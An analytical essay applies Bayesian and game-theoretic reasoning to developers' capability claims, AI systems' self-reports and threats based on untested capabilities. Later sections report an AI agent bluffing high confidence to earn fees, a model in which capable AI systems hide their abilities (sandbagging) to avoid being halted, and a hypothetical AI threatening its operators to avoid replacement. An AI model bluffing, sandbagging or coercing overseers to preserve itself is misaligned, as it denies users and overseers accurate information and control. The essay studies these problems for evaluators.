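The fact that labs carry on is weak evidence about whether they believe their own warnings, with a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1, although a common objection is that a lab that believed them would stop. Gan's model gives a reason why a sincere lab might continue. With illustrative settings, three racing labs get through the dangerous takeoff period in 18 months, and a shared rule on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. Restraint by one lab achieves much less. A lab that sincerely fears the technology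 might therefore keep going and ask governments to slow everyone down, but a lab that wanted publicity might do the same.

### How much cheap talk can convey

In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little asks why anyone would listen to a sender who wants to change their beliefs. One of his answers is that the two sides share some interests. They shared none that mattered in the earlier pooling example, but many developers' interests partly overlap with their audience's. These developers want people to overestimate a model somewhat, but not wildly, because customers who expect far more than the model can do will cancel.

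*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows how much free, uncheckable messages can convey in such cases. The simple version in *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) can be applied to a model's ability. Let *θ* be the share of a company's software tasks that a new model can do unaided. The developer knows *θ*, and the evaluator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The evaluator forms an estimate *a* and wants it to equal *θ*. The developer wants it to equal *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *a* and the value that side wants.

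Exact honest reports can't be an equilibrium. If the evaluator believed every number, a developer with *θ* = 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. An evaluator who expected that would subtract 0.1, and the developer would then add more than 0.1.

Vague reports can give the evaluator truthful information. Suppose the developer says "modest" if *θ* is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above. The evaluator takes the middle of each range, so the estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer with *θ* = 0.25 would like an estimate of 0.35. Saying "strong" would make the estimate 0.30 too high, while saying "modest" makes it only 0.20 too low, so the developer truthfully says "modest". The boundary has to be at 0.3 because a developer with that *θ* would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

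With more messages, the developer must be indifferent at every boundary. If *θₙ* is the *n*th boundary, that condition simplifies to

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n=(\theta_n-\theta_{n-1})+4b$$

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The ranges must fit between 0 and 1, so *N* of them are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. The table shows the most the developer can convey at several levels of bias.

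| Bias *b* | Distinct messages | What the lowest claim means | What the highest claim means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A developer's claims quickly become less informative as its interests diverge from the evaluator's. A developer that wants the estimate to be 25 percentage points too high can't convey anything. Even when the bias is small, low claims narrow down the true figure much more than high ones do. If the developer wants the estimate to be 5 percentage points too high and says that its model can do 95% of the tasks, the evaluator can conclude only that the true figure is above 47%.

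These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the developer's statements carry no information and the evaluator ignores them. The evaluator also has to know *b*, which nobody publishes. The table is therefore more useful for its pattern than for correcting a particular number.

A developer that only wants to make a sale may still be believable when it compares two of its own products. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. If the seller says only which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because it earns the same from either. So a developer's claim that its model is better at code than at law can be informative even when a claim that it is excellent at both isn't. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling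 one of the goods would recommend that one.

### What silence means

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and the models that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981 at the other. In those models, a firm can withhold a result but cannot fake one. A test run by a trusted outside laboratory comes close to this.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises Milgrom's argument that the firm with the best result will publish it. Silence then shows that a firm doesn't have the best result, so the firm with the second-best result publishes too, and so on. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets* illustrates this "unravelling" with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs.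 Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the process continues until anyone who stays silent can be assumed to have a 2.0.

By this argument, an evaluator should assume the worst if a developer chose not to have a neutral laboratory confirm its score when it could have done so cheaply. The inference is weaker when confirmation is expensive. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing one is as bad for the developer as losing 20 points in the evaluator's estimate. If developers below some threshold *T* stay silent, their average score is *T*/2. For a developer at the threshold, publishing and staying silent are equally good, so *T* − 20 = *T*/2 and *T* is 40. A silent developer's expected score is then 20, which is low but not zero.

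For an AI lab, much of that cost may come from what its rivals learn. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors, such as a firm's progress on its own technology, from good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they could all make. When a lab reveals that a new training method works, it tells competitors what to try next.

Silence is weaker evidence still when the developer may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that wouldn't affect future earnings if it came out. In the model that Smith presents from this work, the manager has no information with probability *p* and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the evaluator's estimate for a silent developer is the *T* that solves

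$$T=\frac{50p+(1-p)\,T^2/200}{p+(1-p)\,T/100}$$

The numerator adds up the scores of developers with no result, who average 50, and of developers hiding a score below *T*. The denominator is the share of developers who are silent.

| Chance that no result exists | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 80% | 47 |

Without any information, the estimate would be 50. Silence lowers it to zero if every developer is certain to have a result, but by only nine points if half of them have none.

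When a developer leaves out a test result, an evaluator should find out whether the developer would surely have run that test. If a launch post omits a standard coding benchmark that takes an afternoon to run, the score was probably disappointing. Few developers have run a laboratory trial of whether their model helps amateurs make a pathogen, so the absence of such a trial is very weak evidence about the model.

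A developer may also keep quiet because it is unsure what its audience prefers, which is the situation *Silence is Safest* deals with. An AI developer's audience includes investors who would like a high score on a hacking test and regulators who might not.

Developers sometimes volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did in July when it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Company managers do the same. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the standard disclosure models can't explain how often managers publish unfavourable forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or they may fear a lawsuit if they wait. A developer with a long record of publishing its failures gives an evaluator some reason to read less into its silences.

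### Publishing the best five of twenty tests

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a company that is selling shares and gives investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology. Everything in the presentation may be true, but the investors still don't know what the company left out.

Omitting test results can greatly distort an evaluator's estimate of a model's capability. Suppose a strong model passes each of 20 equally hard tests with probability 0.7, a weak model passes each with probability 0.4, and the results are independent. A developer publishes five passes and doesn't mention the other tests. An evaluator who treats the five as the only tests gives each pass a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Together they give a ratio of 1.75⁵, or about 16, which raises the probability that the model is strong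 from 20% to about 80%.

But the developer chose those five after seeing all the results, so the evidence is only that the model passed at least five times. That is almost certain for a strong model and 95% likely for a weak one. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, which raises the probability that the model is strong from 20% to 21%.

That calculation assumes that the developer always publishes exactly five results, perhaps because five fit on a slide. If it would have published every pass, then the other fifteen results were failures. The ratio becomes 1.75⁵ × 0.5¹⁵, or about 1 in 2,000, so the same five passes are overwhelming evidence that the model is weak. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer chose which results to publish, as well as the results themselves.

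Selective reporting distorts scores as well as passes. If a model's scores on 20 tests follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best five will average about 62. A developer that published that average as the model's typical score would overstate it by about 12 points without altering any result.

If the developer had publicly named the five tests before running any of them, the five passes would have justified the full ratio of 16. Publishing all 20 results would be better still. Fourteen passes would give a ratio of about 39, and eight would give about 1/47. A developer with either result could have produced the slide with five passes.

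### Making a false claim expensive

In the October example, developers with a capable model published the claim 90% of the time and the others 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. If a penalty for false claims cut the 60% to 15%, the ratio would rise to 0.9/0.15 = 6, and the claim would raise a prior of 20% to 60% instead of 27%.

A moderate penalty could deter most false claims. Suppose that the benefit of making a false claim, after allowing for scruples and effort, is spread evenly across developers from −4 to +6 units. With no penalty, the 60% who would benefit make the claim. If a test has a 30% chance of exposing a false claim, and a developer who is exposed loses 15 units, the expected penalty is 4.5 units. Only the 15% of developers who would gain more than that still make the claim.

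The penalty must not also deter honest developers. If honest developers with a capable model fear that a badly run test will make them look like liars, and only 45% of them speak, the ratio falls from 6 to 3.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) lists four ways to attach a cost to a statement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses them to examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The examples in the table apply them to a developer's capability claim.

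| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the claim fails | A promise to refund every customer |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | An expensive launch |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | A five-year lease on a data centre for the model |
| Reducible cost | Now, with money back if the claim holds | A deposit held by a third party |

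Tying hands directly penalises a false claim, but it deters bluffing only if the penalty exceeds what the bluffer gains. Patell and Guest doubt that public promises alone would restrain a state with overwhelming power, since voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary and other countries may no longer be able to punish it. Similarly, concern for its reputation restrains a developer less if it expects to sell its shares before anyone can check the claim.

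A sunk cost is the same whether a claim is true or false, so it is evidence only if an honest claimant gains more from being believed and is therefore willing to spend more. Patell and Guest argue that the reverse is true of claims of restraint: an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one if its rivals leave it alone, so it will be willing to spend just as much. Sunk costs may be better evidence for developers' claims. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to any developer in the first year, and another 10 in the second only if the product works. If a launch costs 12, an honest developer ends up 8 ahead and a bluffer 2 behind, so only the honest one would pay for it. A launch that costs 3 is no evidence either way, because both would pay for it.

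Installment costs, which Quek illustrates with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, have the same problem, since the developer owes them whether or not its claim was true. A long data-centre lease suggests that a developer expects demand for its products, but the developer could expect that demand without having the particular ability it claims.

Reducible costs are more promising. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now and reduce its losses if it does go to war. Patell and Guest apply the idea to restraint by having a state put assets in escrow and get them back if it keeps its word. A developer could deposit 15 units and recover them when an outside test confirms its claim. Unlike a threat to its reputation, this works even if the developer no longer cares about its reputation, because it has already handed over the money. Someone still has to set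 the amount and judge the test. Patell and Guest also warn that a sum that looks large today might be trivial to a country that has powerful AI, and the same could apply to a company that expects to become much richer.

In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could improve it even when low. Quek was studying international relations, so the finding is only suggestive for companies.

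A government's intentions can change after it has sent its signal, a further problem that Patell and Guest call type shift. The same problem applies to a developer's promise to tell the public when its next model becomes dangerous, since the people who made the promise may have left or changed their minds by then. It mostly doesn't apply to a claim about a particular finished model, because the model's weights stay the same.

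### Warnings between rival laboratories

Rival labs are often the best-informed audience for a warning and also the most suspicious. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting risk. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that is shown such evidence may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

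The paper's first result is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high, and even a compelling warning fails to trigger joint action. The second result is that a lab can undermine its rival's trust in shared evidence by sharing only what makes a warning look severe. The reason is probably the same as with the five published tests. If the rival knows that the lab would share five alarming results out of twenty whatever the true level of danger, it has little reason to react to them.

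According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. But a lab that is far ahead may be the first to see a danger, and its competitors may have no model that could reproduce it. Such a lab could let a rival's staff, or an evaluator that both trust, choose the tests and see every result, though it would have to weigh the added credibility against the risk of revealing secrets.

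Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race to deploy AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, a limited disaster would raise the players' estimate of the risk, but it would barely reduce the pressure to deploy first unless it also changed their payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make developers liable for harm. If a lab hears a rival's warning and carries on as before, an outside evaluator can't tell whether it disbelieved the warning or believed it and kept racing, so the lab's inaction is only weak evidence that the warning was false.

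## Judging what an AI system's report about itself is worth

Capability claims can also come from the AI system itself. A coding agent may tell its user that it is 85% sure it has fixed a bug, or a model may fail a hacking test and so appear unable to hack. Such a report can mislead an evaluator because the system misjudges its own abilities, or because its training or instructions reward overstating or hiding them.

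### Systems that misjudge their own abilities

Honest mistakes are the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask a model how likely it is to succeed, let it try, and compare. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines of code. After a model wrote a patch, another copy of the model estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The copy could read the code but not run tests. In a separate condition, a copy estimated the chance of success before the work began.

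| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | Ranking score, before the work | Ranking score, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a task the model solved got a higher estimate than a task it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

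All three models' estimated success rates were more than double their actual rates. An evaluator with a record of past estimates and outcomes can correct for this overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction curve to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the average gap between estimated and actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to one. This kind of correction cannot improve the ranking score, however. A model that estimated 35% for every task and succeeded on 35% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not help a user decide which patches to trust.

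A confident estimate was at best weak evidence of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of failures got an estimate of 70% or more, while 11% of successes got an estimate below 30%. At most 89% of successes can therefore have got 70% or more, which gives such an estimate a likelihood ratio of at most 0.89/0.62, or about 1.4. Starting from the three models' average success rate of 28%, an estimate that high would raise the probability of success to at most 36%.

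Seeing the finished patch seemed to make the estimates worse. In one task, which involved a browser's dark mode, the copy that hadn't seen a patch estimated a 45% chance of success, citing a setting whose exact name nobody could know without looking it up. The copy that read the patch judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The difference between the ranking scores before and after the work is small enough that it may be chance, although it went the same way for all three models.

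Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, a nearly uniform drop that the correction curve could have produced without the bug search. Claude's fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, so searching for bugs may have given it some real information about which patches were bad.

Consulting several models helps less than one might expect. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An evaluator who treated the models' confident predictions as independent evidence would usually have become more certain of the wrong answer.

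Even a large change in a model's confidence may mean little. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more on tasks where the model succeeded. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through a related set of software tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every model's confidence will drift in the same direction.

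Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program. Success earned $1 and failure lost $1, and the contracts were chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that the reports were sincere but wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made money by learning to turn down about half the contracts, although it got no better at predicting which ones it could complete. GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures, but it kept accepting nearly every contract and roughly broke even.

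Most of these models are now well behind the best ones, so an evaluator shouldn't apply these figures to a current system. But better models don't necessarily judge themselves better. Barkan and colleagues compared three families of models on 1,140 short programming tasks and found that self-judgment improved steadily only in Anthropic's Claude models.

Training can make an AI system's reports about itself more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent according to how well its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent's early estimates became useful for picking out the tasks it would fail, and it solved as many tasks as before. But it did not learn to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

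The wording of the question also matters. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill at a described task was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it would do. On individual cases, the models were often more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities. It is therefore better to ask a model for a probability on each of 100 past loans and check the answers than to ask whether it is good at predicting loan defaults.

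### When the system is paid for being believed

Better self-knowledge doesn't help the evaluator if the system earns more by exaggerating. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user with two successive tasks, who can do each one herself or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. A false report carries no penalty, except that the user may stop trusting the agent if it fails.

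Before each task, the agent learns privately whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. In the experimental version, it has an 85% chance of succeeding at an easy task and a 15% chance at a hard one. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most fees. Agents also differ in ability. 80% of tasks are easy for a high-ability agent, compared with 20% for a low-ability one. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or which ability level it has.

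A completed task is worth 1 unit to the user. She can always do it herself, which takes effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to an agent for a fee of 0.10. She should therefore delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. She finds out whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates, so an agent that admits a task is hard loses the fee but avoids a visible failure.

The model's central quantity is a *trust index*, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task rather than from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. Let *h* be the probability that the agent is honest and *q* the probability that the task is easy. If honesty and ability are independent, as they are at the start of the game, the index is

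$$\Psi=\frac{q}{(1-h)(1-q)}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1}{1-h}$$

The version on the right is Bayes' rule in odds form. If every strategic agent bluffs, all agents report high confidence on an easy task and a share 1 − *h* report it on a hard one, so the likelihood ratio (the index) is 1/(1 − *h*). If *h* and *q* are both 0.5 (invented values), the index is 2. A high report then means a 67% chance that the task is easy and a 62% chance of success, so the user delegates. If *h* is only 0.3, the index is 1.4 and the chance of success is 56%. She then does the task herself, because the index is below the break-even value of 1.8.

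Honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium in either round. Suppose the user believed that all agents reported honestly. A high report would convince her that the task was easy, and she would delegate. If the agent failed, she would blame bad luck, since easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. In the first round its reputation would even improve, because the user would take the report as a sign of high ability. Strategic agents would therefore all bluff, making the user's belief false.

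Once a client expects some bluffing, a failure becomes evidence of it, and fear of losing her trust can deter an agent from bluffing. If she trusts the agent so much that one failure wouldn't change her mind, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If it would lose her trust after one failure, and it cares enough about the second fee, it bluffs only some of the time.

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. They told the model that it was strategic and had high ability, gave it its true chance of success, and asked it to maximise its total fees. In about 4,000 trials, the model reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and on 56.0% of hard ones, even though it had been told that it would probably fail the hard ones.

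At those two rates, a high report is about 1.76 times as likely when the task is easy as when it is hard (0.983/0.560). If easy and hard tasks are equally common and every agent behaves like this one, the report raises the chance that the task is easy from 50% to 64%. The chance of success rises from 50% to 59.6%, just short of the 60% at which the user should delegate, so the report doesn't change her decision.

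The ratio would be higher if some agents were honest. If half were honest and the rest behaved like gpt-oss-120b, it would be about 3.5, and the chance of success after a high report would be 70%.

A low report is much stronger evidence than a high one. Strategic agents sent low reports on 1.7% of easy tasks and 44% of hard ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1/26, so a low report reduces the chance that a task is easy from 50% to 4%. Agents had little reason to give up a fee unless they predicted a real risk of failing.

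Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose to this behavior if she took every report at face value. On average, across different mixes of honest and strategic agents, she would lose 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to agents that were all honest. By their figures, she would still lose about 48% of those gains even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, because its reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough.

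The 56% figure is evidence of how often one model bluffs when told to maximise fees, but much weaker evidence of how often deployed systems bluff. The rate also depends on the prompt. Other versions of the instructions gave rates of up to 86%, and at that rate the likelihood ratio of a high report is at most 1.2. More capable models might bluff more. Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, gpt-oss-120b bluffed on only 72%, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

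In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked plainly, it got 73% right, and its stated confidence averaged 82%. Inside the game, it got 67% right, and its stated confidence averaged 86%. The gap between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled, from about 10 to 19 percentage points, mostly because of a drop in accuracy that the authors couldn't explain.

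It is clearer that a confident answer was weaker evidence of correctness inside the game. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time inside it. Comparing those figures with its overall accuracy in each setting gives likelihood ratios of about 2.5 outside the game and 1.4 inside it. An evaluator who relied on the ratio measured in ordinary use would give the model's stated confidence too much weight once the model had an incentive to be chosen.

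### When a high score can get the system halted

In the Confidence Game, a low report is believable because it costs the agent a fee. That changes if overseers shut down any system that looks too capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a paper about bargaining between humans and advanced AI, includes a proposition about sandbagging in that situation.

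In the model, an AI system is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A highly capable system can show its ability in a test or hide it, but hiding lowers its payoff. If it hides, testers detect this with probability *η* and learn that it is highly capable. The humans look at the result and either halt the system or let it continue, and every system values continuing.

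The proposition assumes that humans would halt a system they knew to be highly capable. In an invented example, suppose that a quarter of highly capable systems are misaligned, and that letting a system continue is worth +2 units to humans if it is aligned and −18 if it is misaligned. Continuing is then worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 18 = −3 units on average, so humans do better by halting every system that displays high capability, even though most of these systems are aligned.

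A highly capable system that shows its ability is therefore certain to be halted, whether or not it is aligned, while one that hides has a 1 − *η* chance of continuing. Hiding is better for the system if it loses less by hiding than that chance multiplied by the value of continuing. An aligned system has at least as much reason to hide as a misaligned one, because it also cares about the benefit it would bring to humans. In equilibrium, every highly capable system hides.

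Humans must also be willing to let a low-scoring system continue. Suppose a less capable system is worth 1 unit to them, 20% of systems are highly capable, and testers catch 30% of those that hide their capability. Continuing after a low score then contributes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.38 units on average, so humans continue. If more than about 32% of systems were highly capable, humans would halt the low scorers too, and the equilibrium would break down.

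Mohseni's conclusion that evaluation doesn't reveal capability is exactly right only if testers never catch a hidden ability. A less capable system always gets a low score, and a highly capable one gets a low score when testers miss its hidden ability, which happens with probability 1 − *η*. The likelihood ratio of a low score for high capability is therefore 1 − *η*. In the example this ratio is 0.7, so a low score lowers a 20% prior probability of high capability only to about 15%. If *η* is zero, the ratio is 1 and a low score doesn't change the prior at all.

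Mohseni also concludes that concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. Aligned and misaligned systems hide equally often and testers catch them equally often, so catching a system hiding leaves the probability that it is misaligned at 25%.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for present systems. Humans don't usually shut down a model just because it is capable. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may add safeguards or restrict access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and keep using it. A system that expected extra safeguards would have less to gain by hiding its capabilities than one that expected a shutdown. It is also unclear how consistently current models act to keep themselves running. And a model has to recognise that it is being tested before it can respond to the consequences of the test.

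An evaluator who doubts these assumptions can still use the model by assuming that only a share *k* of highly capable systems hide. If the rest always score high, the likelihood ratio of a low score is *k*(1 − *η*). The table uses the same invented 20% prior and 30% detection rate.

| Share of highly capable systems that hide | Likelihood ratio of a low score | Probability of high capability after a low score |
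|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.07 | 2% |

Poor elicitation raises all three ratios, since a capable system may then get a low score without hiding anything.

The claim about misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. Mohseni's aligned system wants good outcomes for humans but will still deceive its overseers if it expects them to make a mistake. Many developers want a model that tells the truth even then, and such a model would be much less willing to hide. Suppose that 10% of aligned systems hide and 60% of misaligned ones do (invented figures again). Catching a system hiding then has a likelihood ratio of 6 for misalignment and raises a 25% prior to 67%. Mohseni's result is a good reason not to treat concealment as proof of misalignment, but an evaluator who ignored concealment completely would have to believe that training for honesty makes no difference.

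The evidence that models can sandbag is better than the evidence that they choose to. Mohseni cites 2025 work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that people can make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, so a low score can be false. How often a model would underperform without being made to depends on its motives, which the result doesn't address. False low reports were rare in the Confidence Game, but that doesn't settle the question because the model there earned its fees by looking capable.

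Poor self-knowledge may make sandbagging easier to spot. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model has to predict which questions it can answer if it wants to hit a particular score, and that an overconfident model will undershoot. Suppose a model expects to answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but can really answer only 50, all of them among those 80. To score 40, it picks 40 of the 80 at random to answer properly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. It will score about 25. (The numbers are invented.)

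A score of 25 looks suspicious only if the evaluator expected a higher one, and the trend in public models can help set that expectation. A model that underperforms only to stay below a danger threshold doesn't need to hit a particular score, so scoring too low is less of a problem. The most suspicious result is a much lower score on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty, although training a model to refuse dangerous requests can produce the same pattern.

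Mohseni recommends against deciding whether to halt a system based on capability alone, because that rule gives every capable system a reason to hide its capabilities. If overseers let a capable system continue after verifying that it was aligned, an aligned system would have little to gain by hiding them, so concealment would become evidence of misalignment. This requires a reliable way to verify alignment, which Mohseni lists among the tools that people still have to build.

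## Judging threats that rest on untested capabilities

A capability claim can also be part of a threat. An AI system might tell its operators that it will disable their network if they try to replace it, or a criminal might tell a hospital that his model can wipe its records. A target that can't test the claim still has to decide whether to give in. Much of the theory about such decisions comes from the study of war, because states often have to judge the strength of rivals they can't inspect.

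### How two sides can miss a deal

War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the division they expect war to produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

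More generally, let *w* be the probability that state A would win, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of what is in dispute. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share *x* satisfies

$$w-c_A<x<w+c_B$$

This is the bargaining range. Its width is the combined cost of fighting, or $40 in the example, so some deal exists as long as the two sides agree on *w*.

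Disagreement about *w* can eliminate the range. If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and neither will accept less. But a deal is still possible if A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by less than the combined cost, here 40 percentage points. Suppose B gives A a 50% chance of winning, so B would let A have up to $70. If A puts its chance at 80%, it wants at least $60 and the two can settle. If A puts it at 95%, it wants at least $75 and they can't.

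The two sides could in principle compare what they know and agree on an estimate. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep an attack a surprise or to avoid looking like the aggressor. Announcements alone don't solve the problem because every state would make whichever statement led its rival to demand less.

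In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change German minds, though it turned out to be true.

Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how much its own army had improved, which Russia did not. As Fearon points out, announcing this would have achieved nothing, since the Russians had no reason to believe it.

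*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals nearly always have secrets and reasons to bluff, but they usually don't fight. It argues that explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's model can therefore show how an untested capability might lead to a conflict that nobody wanted, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular threat is real.

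### Why AI strength is hard to estimate

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems. He considers systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win.

Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory in a war between humans and AI systems, because there has never been one. Such a war might be fought over data and networks, where there is little military experience. Biological weapons might not affect software. AI systems might make decisions in nanoseconds, but it is hard to say how much that would help them. Their strategies come from training, so people can't infer them from the design, and a system that is predictable in tests may behave differently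 in unfamiliar conditions.

Most of this applies to smaller threats too. A hospital that knows a model's score on a hacking benchmark still doesn't know how likely the model is to get through the hospital's own defences.

Goldstein considers the optimistic objection that uncertainty isn't the same as disagreement. If humans and AI systems were both very unsure who would win, they might both settle on 50%, and the bargaining range would be intact. He gives three reasons why their estimates might still diverge. AI systems may analyse data differently from people. Humans may be overconfident because they can't imagine AI as a real adversary. Each side may also bluff, and he suspects that bluffing has more effect when so little is known about the true strengths.

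Fearon would not count different ways of analysing data as a rational explanation of war, because he follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information reach the same probabilities. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy. Revealing a secret may help if the secret caused the disagreement, but more data may not help two sides that draw different conclusions from the same data. To address both problems, Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and systems that analyse information in ways similar to human reasoning.

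AI systems may be overconfident as well. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted success rates more than twice as high as their actual ones. If both sides overrate themselves, each side's error widens the gap between their estimates.

I doubt that disagreement alone would often prevent a settlement, however, because a war between humanity and AI could be extremely destructive. If each side lost the equivalent of 45% of what was at stake, their estimates of humanity's chance of winning would have to differ by 90 percentage points to rule out every deal. Goldstein's argument is stronger for limited conflicts, in which each side would lose little by fighting and a modest disagreement can prevent a settlement.

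Accurate measurement wouldn't remove the danger either. Two sides that agree on their current strengths may still fight if one expects the other to become much stronger and then break its promises. Goldstein treats this commitment problem as a separate cause of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which is about rivalry between states, considers it a bigger risk than private information.

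### Able and willing

A target needs to know the chance that the threatener will act if it refuses:

$$P(\text{carries it out})=P(\text{able})\times P(\text{willing}\mid\text{able})$$

Evidence about capability affects only the first factor. Suppose a target thinks there is a 60% chance that the threatener can attack and, if it can, a 30% chance that it would do so after a refusal. (These figures and those in the bluffing and refusal examples below are invented.) The chance of an attack after a refusal is 18%. Even a perfect demonstration of the ability would raise that chance only to 30%.

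A threatener may be unwilling to carry out its threat, because doing so usually has some downside for it and the target has already refused by then. It may still go ahead to protect its reputation, out of anger, or because it has bound itself to do so.

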